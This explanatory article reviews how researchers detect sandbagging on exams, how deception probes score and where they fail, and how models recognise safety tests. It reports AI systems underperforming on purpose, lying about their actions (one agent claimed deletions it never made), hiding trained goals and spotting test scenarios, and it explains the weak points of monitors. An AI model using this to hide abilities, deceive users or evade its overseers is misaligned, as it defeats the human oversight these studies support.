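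*AI detectors and the fairness gap*, from the British higher education think tank HEPI, concludes that no single accuracy figure applies to all detectors. A single figure can mislead even for one detector in one school. Suppose that a tenth of the students are non-native speakers with a false positive rate of 5%, and that the rate for everyone else is 0.1%. The overall rate is 0.59%, which meets a cap of 1%, even though non-native speakers face 50 times the risk of other students. A cap protects students only if it applies to each group separately, which requires enough human-written texts from each group. To show that a group's rate is below 0.5%, a detector would have to process about 600 of that group's essays without a false flag.

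## Does a chance-level exam score show ignorance or hiding?

Safety testers who give a language model a four-option exam on dangerous knowledge, such as WMDP, usually hope it will score around 25%, which is what a model without that knowledge should get by guessing. But a model that knows the answers and is deliberately underperforming would aim for the same score.

Suppose one model knows nothing and another knows everything, but both pick each letter uniformly at random. Both produce every possible answer sheet with the same probability, so no observer can tell them apart from their answers, however long the exam is. Testers who see only the answers can therefore detect a sandbagger only if it imitates ignorance badly. People who fake memory loss or other impairments often do so badly, and forensic psychologists have spent decades working out how to catch them.

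### Scores too low for guessing

*Effectiveness of the forced‐choice coin test for detecting malingering* (Tsuji, 2023) describes a theft suspect who claimed to have an intellectual disability. In more than ten trials, Tsuji showed the suspect two small sets of coins and asked which was worth more. The suspect picked the wrong set every time. Someone guessing would get ten in a row wrong with a probability of (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.1%, so the suspect almost certainly knew which set was worth more.

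Psychologists call this method symptom validity testing. *A Retrospective Analysis of Rates of Malingering in a Forensic Psychiatry Practice* (2025) calls scores below chance the best determinant of malingering, which means faking or exaggerating symptoms for gain.

*A Review of Approaches to Detecting Malingering in Forensic Contexts* (Walczyk, Sewell and DiBenedetto, 2018) describes the Test of Memory Malingering. The examinee looks at 50 line drawings, then sees each one next to a new drawing and has to pick the familiar one. After each choice, the examiner says whether it was right. A second round follows, and examinees who do badly in it take a third.

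A guesser averages 25 out of 50 and scores 17 or lower only 1.6% of the time, so a score below 18 counts as below chance. *Towards Solving the Riddle of Forgetting in Functional Amnesia* (Staniloiu and Markowitsch, 2012) describes a patient who scored 26, 15 and 23. A guesser would score 15 or lower in at least one of three rounds only about 1% of the time, but the other two scores look like guessing.

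### Why clinicians use 45 instead of 18

The usual cut-off on this test is much higher, at 45. Clinicians become suspicious of scores below that because recognising a drawing is easier than it looks and most people with real memory problems do well. Even dementia seldom reduces people to guessing. *To adjust or not to adjust*, a study of older adults, found that the best second-round cut-off for people with dementia was 32, and 94% of the genuine patients scored 33 or more, which is significantly better than guessing. For most examinees, then, a score at chance is a reason for suspicion.

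Schindler, Kissler and colleagues (2013), in *Using the yes/no recognition response pattern to detect memory malingering*, asked 20 volunteers to fake memory problems and 20 to answer normally. The cut-off of 45 flagged 16 of the fakers and none of the others, giving a sensitivity (true positive rate) of 80% and a specificity (share of honest examinees cleared) of 100%. With only 20 honest examinees, the true false positive rate could still be as high as 14%, and results from healthy volunteers can't show how often real patients would fail. Becke, Tucha and colleagues (2021), in *Non-credible symptom report in the clinical evaluation of adult ADHD*, cite lower figures for the same cut-off, a sensitivity of 56% and a specificity of 93%. As with text detectors, how strongly a failed test suggests faking also depends on the base rate, as *Performance Validity Test Failure in the Clinical Population*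 points out.

The below-chance rule would miss many of the people whom the higher cut-off catches. Schindler and colleagues also tested 51 people claiming compensation, and 11 of them scored below 45. Those 11 scored between 16 and 43, with an average of about 35, so at most three of them can have scored below 18. Most did better than a guesser would, but worse than people with real memory problems usually do.

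The below-chance rule rarely flags an honest person, because the tester sets the threshold so that even a pure guesser seldom falls below it. It misses many fakers because they don't need to score that low. *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders* (Orthey, Vrij and colleagues, 2019) reports that in laboratory studies the rule catches 40% to 60% of people told to fake and clears about 95% of genuine cases. About 40% of fakers say they deliberately picked wrong answers. Another 45% to 50% say they mixed right and wrong answers to stay near chance, as a careful sandbagger would.

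### People are poor at imitating chance

Orthey and colleagues tested whether people who aim for a chance-level score can be detected in other ways. They asked students to fake red-green colour blindness on 100 trials. In each trial, students saw a red square and a green square and were asked to pick the green one. The analysis covered the 73 students who said they had tried to look random. In the standard version of the test, the number of correct answers barely distinguished them from computer-simulated guessers, with an AUROC of 0.53.

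The order of the answers was more useful. A guesser switches between right and wrong about half the time, but people who try to look random switch about 60% of the time. That adds about ten switches over 100 trials, or two standard deviations, but only about two switches over 20 trials, which could easily be due to luck. If every faker had switched 60% of the time, counting switches would have given an AUROC of about 0.92. The actual figure was 0.69, so many fakers must have imitated randomness better.

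In another version of the test, Orthey and colleagues made some of the squares fainter. This should make no difference to someone who cannot tell red from green, but the fakers had to decide how a colour-blind person would react. For 28% of them, the share of right answers rose or fell significantly with the strength of the colour, compared with 5% of simulated guessers.

Fakers seem to adjust their scores to how hard a test looks. Orthey and colleagues retell the case of a suspected faker who had to recognise a five-digit number after a delay. The patient scored at chance after five seconds and below chance after 10 and 15 seconds, although even a five-year-old scored above chance at all three delays. Greve, Binder and Bianchini (2009), in *Rates of below-chance performance in forced-choice symptom validity tests*, found a similar pattern among 1,032 people they examined in legal or compensation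 cases. In two of the three tests they compared, the sections that looked harder produced more below-chance scores. The Test of Memory Malingering produced the fewest of the three.

### More options make avoidance harder to see

Many AI exams have four or ten options per question, which weakens the below-chance rule. The table assumes an exam of 100 questions and a one-sided test at the 5% level. The last two columns describe a model that knows 30% of the answers, picks a wrong option on those questions, and guesses on the rest.

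| Options | Chance level | Highest score significantly below chance | Average score of the avoiding model | Probability of catching it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 41 | 35 | 91% |
| 4 | 25% | 17 | 17.5 | 51% |
| 10 | 10% | 4 | 7 | 16% |

With ten options per question, guessing already produces a score close to zero, so avoiding the right answers can't lower it much further. On a short exam, there may be no score low enough to be significantly below chance, as *Chance-level hit rates in closed-set, forced-choice audiometry* (Steffens, Steffens and Marcrum, 2020) explains for hearing tests. Even a score of zero is significantly below chance only if the exam has at least 5 questions with two options, 11 with four or 29 with ten. Testers who want to look for below-chance scores on a ten-option exam could show the model only two of the options for each question.

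### What small models did when told to underperform

In the first of two preregistered studies, Cacioli told three small models, with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters, to underperform. Each answered 500 ten-option questions in each of four subjects, for 12 combinations of model and subject. Cacioli had decided in advance that the below-chance rule would be worth pursuing only if at least three of the 12 scored significantly below chance. After correction for 12 comparisons, a score had to be about 6% or less to count, and none of the 12 was below 10%, the chance level.

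The instruction to underperform had little effect on Qwen-2.5-7B and Phi-3.5-mini, which gave the same answer as before to between 61% and 89% of the questions in each subject. They could avoid right answers when told to pick the option least likely to be correct, scoring between 2.4% and 5.4% in six of eight cases. Llama-3-8B did respond to the instruction to underperform, but it favoured the letters E and F, which made up 58% of its answers. In physics, this raised its accuracy by 33 percentage points on the questions whose right answer was E.

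The options had been in a fixed order, so the model might have chosen E and F because the wrong answers there were tempting. In *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging*, Cacioli (2026) therefore repeated the test on 2,000 questions with every option moved to a different letter. A model that chose by letter would tend to repeat its letter instead of following the option to its new place, as a model that chose by content would. Cacioli decided in advance that the model had to repeat its letter on more than 50% of the questions to confirm that it chose by letter.

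Llama repeated its letter on only 37.3% of the questions, so the test did not confirm the idea, but the other results strongly supported it. The model chose E 51.2% of the time before the options moved and 49.9% of the time afterwards. The total variation distance between its distributions of letter choices in the two orders was 0.025, compared with 0.481 between honest answering and underperforming. After the move, its accuracy was 72.1% when the right answer was at E and 4.3% when it was at A.

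Cacioli concludes that the 50% threshold was miscalibrated, because it was based on the assumption that a model choosing by letter would repeat its letter almost every time. A model that ignored the options and drew a fresh letter each time from Llama's overall distribution would repeat its letter only about 31% of the time, so it would have failed a test meant to identify that behaviour. Researchers can avoid this mistake by first calculating what score the behaviour they are looking for would produce, and then setting the threshold.

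Cacioli suggests treating lopsided letter choices as a warning sign of sandbagging, but the evidence comes from one small model that obeyed an explicit instruction. The sign's false-alarm rate is unknown, and honest models also favour certain letters when they are unsure. A more capable model might choose plausible wrong answers by their content and leave no such pattern. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports that models with stronger reasoning and instruction-following were more susceptible to sandbagging when a prompt gave them a target score, which is another reason not to generalise from small models.

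### An auditing game with five models

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a more demanding test, which the UK AI Security Institute ran with outside researchers. One team prepared five models. Two underperformed on at least one exam, and a password restored their full performance, so the researchers could confirm that the ability was there. The other three were benign, although some had odd habits, such as switching languages while reasoning. A second team, the auditors, had to work out which models were sandbagging.

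To win, the auditors had to assign a probability of sandbagging of at least 90% to each sandbagger and at most 50% to each benign model. A referee also had to rate the legibility of their evidence against each accused model at least 4 out of 7. In the first phase, they had 160 person-hours to read the models' answers, try different prompts and examine activations with deception probes. In the second phase, they had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. The table shows the probabilities they gave.

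| Model | Truth | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many exams | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on one exam | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign | 95% | 95% |

The auditors got one model right in the first phase and two in the second. After the first phase, they wrote that Cedar was the only model fit for deployment. The probabilities they reported are also hard to take as honest estimates, because the pass criteria probably distorted them. Taylor and colleagues think the auditors exaggerated their confidence to meet the rules for winning, and two of the second-phase figures are 49%, just under the limit for a benign model.

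The auditors raised false alarms about all three benign models in the first phase. One of them, Yew, was a copy of a weak model that the auditors had as a trusted reference, but it appeared to be much larger. They expected it to perform better and became suspicious when it made a small model's mistakes. The cut-off of 45 in the memory test works because clinicians know how real patients score, but the auditors had no such knowledge about Yew.

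Baobab scored 49.9% on a four-option science exam, compared with the reference model's 30%. Chance on that exam is 25%, so a score near 50% has no special meaning. An AI agent that helped the auditors read transcripts still treated the score as a warning sign, writing that a result of almost exactly 50% "suggests possible calibration to appear neither suspiciously weak nor strong".

Prompts were no more reliable. The auditors tried many, including Bible verses, and looked for surprising improvements, but some benign models improved as much as the sandbaggers. Asking a model directly also produces false alarms. *Did you lie?* (2026) asked ordinary Llama models 11 yes/no questions about sandbagging. The 70-billion-parameter model gave answers that falsely indicated sandbagging on three of them, and the 8-billion-parameter model did so on six.

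In an earlier trial game with five simpler models, the auditors identified one of the two sandbaggers and raised no false alarms. So the false-alarm rate depended heavily on which benign models the first team chose.

Taylor and colleagues say that ten models and a single team of auditors are too few to estimate error rates. In the first phase of the final game, the auditors caught one of two sandbaggers, so the 95% interval for their true positive rate is about 1% to 99%. They wrongly flagged all three benign models, which gives an interval of 29% to 100% for their false positive rate. Someone tossing a coin for each model would get two or fewer right half the time. To show that their false positive rate was below 5%, the auditors would have to examine about 60 benign models without a false alarm. Even then, the figure would apply only to similar models, and the models in this game came from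 people trying to fool the auditors.

### Removing underperformance is easier than detecting it

The auditors' most useful method was to train a model on one correct worked answer from an exam and then give it the exam again. One example can't teach a model the answers to hundreds of unrelated questions, so if its score jumps, most of the ability was probably there already. The auditors caught Cedar this way, because its score rose sharply on many exams, roughly in line with how much ability it had been hiding.

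They ran out of time to try this on Oak's cybersecurity exam or on Yew. Later analysis showed it would have raised Oak's score by about 35 points. Taylor and colleagues think this would have exposed Oak, and that training Yew would probably have reduced suspicion of it.

Training also improves honest models, which may have needed only an example of how to approach the task. Baobab gained 10 points on the science exam, so the auditors continued to suspect it. The trusted reference model gained 10 points on a reasoning exam. Most models rose to nearly 100% at noughts and crosses because their opponent always played the same way, so they could repeat the winning moves from the example.

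An increase after training is therefore the sum of two things:

gain = hidden ability + ordinary improvement

The game's rules counted a model as sandbagging if it hid at least 10 points on some exam. Since benign models could also gain 10 points from training, no threshold could reliably catch every sandbagger hiding only 10 points and also clear every benign model. The auditors also used the stage of training with the highest score, which exaggerates the gain for both honest and dishonest models. Auditors can correctly accuse a model of sandbagging and still misjudge how much it hid. Oak gained about 35 points from training, but its password restored only 13, so most of the gain went beyond the hidden ability that the password revealed.

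For a safety decision, however, the tester may not need to know whether a model was hiding knowledge or just needed an example. Suppose a model scores 25% on an exam about dangerous knowledge and 60% after training on one correct answer. In either case, somebody with access to the model could get the same 60% out of it, so the tester can use that score to choose safeguards. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers train models on examples from the exam to remove possible sandbagging, whether or not they suspect any.

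Other studies find that this kind of training recovers hidden ability well. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) calls it the most widely adopted approach. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, matched its results by adjusting the models' internal activations instead of their weights. Across eleven models that hid their ability unless given a password, they recovered 94% to 101% of the gap between the hidden and honest scores. After they fitted the method on school science questions, it also brought out withheld knowledge on the WMDP exam, so a tester might not need a set of correct answers to dangerous questions.

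These percentages don't measure how often the method would raise a false alarm, because Le and colleagues already knew that the models were sandbagging and what their honest scores were. They also found that the adjustment depends on how a model came to sandbag, which the tester of an unfamiliar model may not know.

Training can also fail to expose sandbagging. In the auditing game, training on other exams worked against Cedar, which underperformed broadly, but Oak underperformed on only one exam, and the example had to come from that exam. Taylor and colleagues also warn that models researchers have locked with a password may be easier to unlock than a model that sandbags for its own reasons. If a model still scores at chance after training on correct answers from the same exam, ignorance becomes more likely, but how much more likely depends on whether the training would have worked on that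 kind of sandbagger.

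## What does a deception probe's score prove?

Two models can give identical answers on a test, one by guessing and the other by hiding what it knows. Researchers use deception probes to look for this difference inside the models. They hope a probe will flag a model when it lies, so that the absence of a flag is a sign of honesty.

### How a linear probe works

As a language model processes a text, each of its layers turns every token into a list of activations, usually a few thousand numbers. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

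score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b

Here the a's are the activations at one layer, the w's are the weights and b is a constant. Researchers fit the weights to labelled examples, so that deceptive ones tend to score high and honest ones low. To monitor a new response, they typically average the score over its tokens and flag the response if the average exceeds a threshold.

A widely used recipe for training deception probes comes from a 2025 study by Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes and builds on it. Researchers insert simple statements as the model's replies, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth". In half of the examples, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be an honest person, and in the other half a deceptive one. They train the probe on each statement without its last five tokens, so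 the text stops before the model has said anything true or false. The probe therefore learns to detect the instruction to deceive, and researchers hope it will also detect real lies.

### Chance on a small model, 90% on a larger one

In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) had six models argue for right and wrong answers to exam questions, then trained probes to tell the two kinds of argument apart. The probes did no better than chance on models with 1.5 billion parameters, but they were right 70–80% of the time on models with 7 billion or more, and over 90% of the time on a version trained to reason step by step.

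The chance score doesn't show that the small models were honest, because the researchers had told them to argue for wrong answers. A small model may not know which answers are wrong, or may represent that knowledge in a form that a weighted sum can't detect. Some labels may also have been wrong, since an evaluator classed only 66.5% of the smallest Qwen model's responses as deceptive, compared with 79.2% for the largest. But even if a third of the "deceptive" arguments had really been honest, a perfect detector would have been right about 83% of the time, so wrong labels can't fully explain the chance score.

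A probe's score also depends on which layer it reads. Even on the larger models, probes that read an early layer scored close to 50%, and accuracy peaked about two-thirds of the way through the network. A researcher who tested only the early layers would have found scores near chance on every model.

### A probe can follow the wrong thing

For *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), Jayabahu designed a game in which a model knows a secret bit (0 or 1) and should report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. Jayabahu trained a probe to read the true bit, using only conversations with allies. In those conversations, the true bit always matches the answer the game calls for, so the training data can't show which of the two the probe follows. In conversations with rivals, the two are always opposites.

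On a model that lied to rivals every time, this probe had an AUROC of 0.006. A probe trained on conversations with both allies and rivals scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the low score doesn't show that the model had learned to conceal the truth from the first probe. The prompt states the bit, however, so the second probe may have read a stored copy of it. A probe that followed the truth and the required answer equally would score 0.5 with rivals, because the two would cancel out, and the model would appear to contain no information about the bit.

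Testing the probe on more honest conversations doesn't reveal the problem. On another model, two probes were perfectly accurate on conversations with allies, but on the same set of conversations with rivals, one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986.

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight published probes for similar confusions. In one test, the model is told to give the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets. The correct answer, "(13)", breaks this instruction, while the wrong answer, "[11]", follows it. A probe that tracks obedience instead of truth will rate the wrong answer as more truthful. The other two tests separate truth from what the model rates as likely and from the beliefs of a character it is playing. Every probe failed at least one of the three tests. A new probe, whose training data included answers that conflict with instructions,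 passed all three.

### Matching the probe to the lie

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes to find out which choices affect AUROC most. The pair of honest and deceptive instructions explained 70.6% of the variance, compared with 2.7% for the layer, 2.5% for the facts in the training examples, and 0.6% for the choice of tokens. On a larger model, the instructions explained 71.0%.

With the default instructions, the probe's AUROC averaged 0.689 over ten test sets. Its AUROC was 0.518, practically chance, for sandbagging and 0.374 for lies told under pressure about well-known facts. In one example, a model playing a Boeing spokesperson truthfully answered an awkward question about the 737 MAX, and the default probe flagged the answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that this probe may score truthful answers as deceptive when the model's role calls for a lie.

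The researchers then wrote instructions for 16 kinds of deception. A probe trained with the concealment instructions raised the sandbagging score to 0.657, and one trained with the instructions for lying under pressure raised the 0.374 score to 0.697. The default probe's near-chance score for sandbagging was therefore partly due to its training instructions.

Using the best of these probes for each test set gives an average of 0.797, but this overstates performance because the researchers chose the probes after seeing the results. In a fairer test on new examples of each kind of deception, the matching probe beat the default one in 12 of 16 cases and ranked in the top three in 8, compared with about 3 expected by chance. Matching seems to help, but testers must know what kind of deception they are looking for. More varied training alone may not be enough. When *Did you lie?* used a more varied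 set of instructions, median balanced accuracy across its models fell slightly, from 0.84 to 0.81.

### How an AUROC of 0.979 can miss four lies in five

*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on everyday tasks, such as returning a purchase, under pressures such as conflicting orders or broken tools. A language model then judged whether each agent's report misled the user. In one task, Gemini 3.1 Pro ran out of search queries and deleted no emails, but reported that it had deleted every eligible one.

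A probe for false claims had an AUROC of 0.979 on 37 deceptive and 295 other runs by Gemini models. The table shows how many deceptive runs it caught at three thresholds.

| False alarms per honest turn | Deceptive runs caught | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7 of 37 (19%) | 9–34% |
| 2% | 21 of 37 (57%) | 41–71% |
| 5% | 37 of 37 (100%) | 91–100% |

AUROC averages the catch rate over every false positive rate from 0% to 100%, and most of those rates would be useless in practice. A probe that caught no deception at false positive rates below 2% and all of it at higher rates would have an AUROC of 0.98.

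The table also mixes two units, because Zhang and colleagues count false alarms per turn and catches per run. Runs averaged 16 turns, so if false alarms were independent, a rate of 2% per turn would lead to at least one alarm in 28% of honest runs. The true figure is probably much lower. The counts of 37 and 295 suggest that the AUROC compares whole runs. If it does, a value of 0.979 is possible only if at most about 5% of honest runs triggered an alarm at this threshold.

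Zhang and colleagues took the activations from another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed the agents' transcripts. Their probe can therefore pick up signs that a report contradicts the record, but it has no access to what Gemini was computing when it wrote the report.

### Setting a threshold on ordinary traffic

Researchers usually choose a threshold by running the probe on innocent conversations and allowing a small share of false alarms. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used Alpaca, a collection of ordinary requests to a chatbot, and allowed false alarms on 1% of it. With that threshold, they reported catching 96% of lies in a set of role-playing scenarios.

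*Did you lie?* reproduced this figure only by copying an apparent error in the published code. The code set the threshold so that 1% of individual tokens exceeded it, but the paper described a limit of 1% of whole responses. With the threshold corrected, the probe caught 73.2%.

For agents, a probe's measured performance also depends on whether it is counted per call or per episode. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) describes a probe for agents that have been recruited to leak information. When the threshold was set to flag about 5% of innocent calls to the model, the probe caught most leaking calls during development. When it was set to flag 5% of innocent episodes, each made up of many calls, the probe caught only about a third of leaking episodes before the first leak.

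A strict threshold can also make a useful probe look worthless. In *Did you lie?*, the Goldowsky-Dill probe had a median balanced accuracy of 0.52 on models trained to lie, which is close to chance, but its median AUROC was 0.75. In the bell-curve model, a probe with that AUROC detects about 8% of lies at a 1% false positive rate, which gives a balanced accuracy of 0.54. So the probe's low balanced accuracy is due at least as much to the threshold as to the probe itself.

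A threshold based on few examples is unreliable. If researchers aim for a 1% false positive rate by choosing the threshold that exactly three of 300 innocent conversations reach, the actual rate could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 2.4%. That uncertainty makes the catch rate hard to interpret, since in *AgentDecept*, raising the false positive rate from 1% to 2% tripled the number of deceptive runs caught. With 10,000 innocent conversations, the range would shrink to about 0.8–1.2%.

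Researchers should then check the threshold on fresh conversations. As with text detectors, if there are no alarms in n conversations, the upper limit on the alarm rate is about 3/n, so no alarms in all 300 would put the rate below about 1%. But a probe with a true alarm rate of 0.5% would fail this test 78% of the time. Allowing up to 12 alarms in a larger sample gives the same protection and lets that probe pass about 80% of the time.

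| Rate to rule out | Innocent examples, no alarms allowed | Innocent examples, up to 12 alarms allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 1,950 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 19,500 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 195,000 |

These numbers assume independent examples, so 300 turns from 20 conversations provide less evidence than 300 separate conversations. The examples must also resemble the traffic the probe will monitor. Natarajan and colleagues found that the default probe flagged a lot of harmless fiction, a problem that a test on ordinary requests could easily miss.

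### What counts as a lie?

All these scores depend on someone correctly labelling which examples are deceptive. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can label with confidence. They worry most about strategic deception, in which a model tries to give someone a false belief to achieve a goal.

One problem is that deceptive behaviour can be a reflex. An opossum that plays dead deceives predators without planning to. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may likewise have learned a simple response, with no aim of misleading her.

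Role-play creates another ambiguity. One benchmark prompt casts the model as a secret service agent who has a reason to hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the President a false assurance, but wrote it like a scene in a novel, with descriptions of the agent's posture and voice. The benchmark would count this as dishonest, though Gemini may have been treating the prompt as a request for fiction.

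Prompts can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. If Gemini had come to believe this, calling itself Qwen was a mistake rather than a lie.

They consider five ways around these problems and think that each helps but leaves something unsolved.

| Workaround | Advantage | What remains unsolved |
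|---|---|---|
| Detect known falsehoods instead of deceptive intent | Falsehoods are easier to produce | Researchers still have to show what the model believes |
| Take labels from the model's written reasoning | A stated plan to deceive is usually clear evidence | Deception that the model never writes down gets labelled honest |
| Train a model to hold a belief and lie about it | Researchers know which belief they tried to instil | The model may have learned only a reflex, and hiding the belief makes it harder to verify |
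| Study deception in realistic tasks | A model's actions can contradict its words | There are more innocent explanations to rule out |
| Hope that probes trained on simple lies also detect strategic ones | This kind of generalisation often works in machine learning | Nobody can test it without clear examples of strategic deception |

*Did you lie?* combined two of these approaches. It trained 13 models to hide something and, when collecting their lies to test detectors on, kept only those whose written reasoning clearly showed the hidden belief. For example, one model reasons that it knows the user is female, then tells her that it has no information about her gender. Selecting lies this way makes the labels more trustworthy, but the paper acknowledges that proving a model believes the opposite of what it says is itself a form of lie detection. Researchers can therefore test probes only on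 lies that some other method has already exposed.

### What a silent probe can support

The evidence from a silent probe depends on how often the probe would have caught a lie:

odds of a lie after silence = odds before × (1 − TPR)/(1 − FPR)

Suppose a tester thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is lying. If the probe catches 19% of such lies and wrongly flags 1% of honest responses, a response it doesn't flag still has about an 8% chance of being a lie. If the probe catches 57% and wrongly flags 2%, the chance falls to about 5%.

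Measuring the catch rate in the wrong situation can make this calculation badly misleading. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained a model to steer business customers towards a fictional company called Bird Labs and to deny doing so. When the prompt said the user was a business customer, their probe caught 94% of these denials with 2% false alarms, so getting no alarm would cut a 10% suspicion to 0.7%. When the prompt said the user was on the free plan, the model behaved normally but still denied having the goal. The probe caught only 2% of those denials, so getting no alarm would leave the suspicion at 10%.

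Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the free-plan persona may "believe" its denial. If so, a low probe score could correctly indicate that the model isn't lying, even though the same model would promote Bird Labs to the next business customer. A low score therefore can't show that a model has no hidden goal. If the probe reliably detects a particular kind of lie in a particular situation, a low score can support the narrower claim that the model probably wasn't telling that kind of lie there.

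The best positive control is a known lie told by the same model, in the same persona, in answer to the same kind of question. Hollinsworth and colleagues came close to this with a model trained to underperform in maths. Their probe barely separated the model's false denials from honest ones, with an AUROC of 0.63. When they put an example of the underperformance in the conversation, the AUROC rose to 0.93. The probe could evidently detect this lie, so the earlier score may have been low because the model was unaware that it underperformed.

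Lies that a prompt asks for are easier to produce but make a weaker control. In *Did you lie?*, the Goldowsky-Dill probe had a median balanced accuracy of 0.85 on prompted lies, compared with 0.52 on trained ones. Testers also need controls in which the truthful answer breaks an instruction or departs from a role, to check that the probe isn't tracking obedience.

A probe's result on a control, even a good one, doesn't carry over to other probes. Seven of the eight models with hidden goals in *Telling FIBS* came from *Did you lie?*, where most detectors had done poorly. Probes trained on a larger and more varied dataset reached AUROCs above 0.9 on five of the eight. Asking each model whether it had been truthful and comparing the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no" worked about as well.

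None of the models in *Did you lie?* had learned to evade the probes. A model that benefits from staying undetected might learn to, or might make its lies easy to detect while researchers are testing the probe. *Did you lie?* therefore proposes contests in which one team trains models directly against the detector and another tries to catch their lies.

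## When is a safety test realistic enough that a model cannot spot it?

Many safety tests simulate a situation that would be dangerous in reality, such as giving an AI agent a chance to sabotage its employer's research. If the model recognises the simulation, its good behaviour there is weak evidence of how it would behave in real use. Test designers therefore want the model to do no better than chance at telling tests from real use.

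*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites an outside evaluator that declined to say whether a leading model was misaligned, because the model often said it suspected it was being tested, which made the results unreliable.

### Asking models which transcripts are tests

Li and colleagues gave 12 models 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from deployment. Each model answered up to five questions about a transcript, and the transcript's score was the share of answers that meant "test". The models' AUROCs were between 0.76 and 0.89. Google's older model scored 0.76 and its newer one 0.87.

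The wording of the questions matters a lot. Li and colleagues started with 20 questions and used a fifth of the transcripts to find the best set for each model. This raised AUROC by up to 0.08 over a fixed set that earlier researchers had chosen using a single model. On transcripts from two benchmarks of practical work, GPT-5.4 almost never answered "test" when asked about the motivation for the conversation, but usually did when asked where the conversation came from. A tester who asked only about motivation would have thought these benchmarks very realistic.

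The deployment transcripts cause another problem, because many different models wrote the replies. Li and colleagues had six models judge real conversations from all six. Every judge rated Claude Opus 4.5's conversations as the most like deployment. Although all the conversations were real, which model wrote the replies explained 11.25% of the variation in scores.

To reduce this effect, Li and colleagues use a correction called harmonisation. They group the deployment transcripts by type (chat or agent work) and by the family of the model that wrote them. They express each score as a number of standard deviations from its group's average, then convert it back using the average and standard deviation for the judge's own family. The final score is 90% original and 10% converted. Suppose a transcript scores 0.8, its group averages 0.6, the judge's own family averages 0.4, and both standard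 deviations are 0.2. The converted score is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, and the final score is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.78.

Harmonisation raised AUROC by 0.03 to 0.07 for the six models it was tried on. The AUROC range of 0.76 to 0.89 doesn't include this correction, so it may understate how well the models recognise tests. But some of the gain could come from breaking ties. Five yes/no answers allow only six scores, so many test and deployment transcripts score the same, and a small shift in the deployment scores separates them.

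The correction also doesn't balance the kinds of work in the two sets. About 76% of the test transcripts are chats, compared with 56% of the deployment transcripts. A model that labeled every chat a test and all agent work real would have an AUROC of 0.60 without detecting anything artificial.

### Clues from the task and from the environment

A model can recognise a test by its task, if the task is more dramatic than what real users usually ask for, or by its environment, for example when a tool returns an implausible result. Souly, Kirk and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) separated these two kinds of clue in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026). They tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while acting as assistants inside an AI company. They found no sabotage, but that is reassuring only if the models did not recognise the scenarios as tests.

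Souly and colleagues measured awareness in two ways. Unprompted awareness means that a model mentions a possible test without being asked, in its reasoning or its output. Prompted awareness is the ability to tell tests from deployment when asked. The two measures can rank models differently. With reasoning switched on, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned a possible test in 36.3% of cases and a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5 in 17.1%. But when asked directly, the Opus preview was slightly better at telling tests from deployment. GPT-5 never mentioned a test, though the researchers could not read its reasoning.

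To isolate the clues that come from the environment, the researchers took real coding sessions by the Institute's staff and simulated the same tasks. They showed each model one real and one simulated transcript and asked which was the test. Most models were right less than half the time, and the best, the Opus preview, was right 62% of the time. All the models could still distinguish the simulated sabotage scenarios from the real sessions, often because the stakes in the scenarios were so high.

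Souly and colleagues call the results on matched tasks near chance, but this understates how well the Opus preview did. It scored 62%, which corresponds to a d' of 0.43. Its score may partly reflect differences in writing style, because Sonnet 4.5 wrote the replies in all the real sessions, while each judge wrote the replies in its own simulated sessions.

### Making simulations more convincing

In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) tried to make simulated tests harder to recognise. They used Petri, a program in which an auditor model plays the user and simulates the tools for a target model. They then showed the target pairs of conversations, one an audit and one real, and asked which was more realistic. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which the target chose the audit. A rate well below 50%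 means the target can spot the audits.

In the main method, a copy of the target criticises each of the auditor's planned moves, and the auditor rewrites it. The auditor revises four drafts in parallel this way, and the copy picks the one that seems most like deployment. The table shows the win rates with and without this method, with d' calculated from the two-alternative formula.

| Target | Win rate without | Win rate with | d' without | d' with |
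|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | 2.9 | 2.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | 3.3 | 2.2 |

These are substantial gains, but GPT-5.5 still picked out the audit 94% of the time. The topic may explain some of that success, since the audits tested for misconduct and the comparison conversations were ordinary chats.

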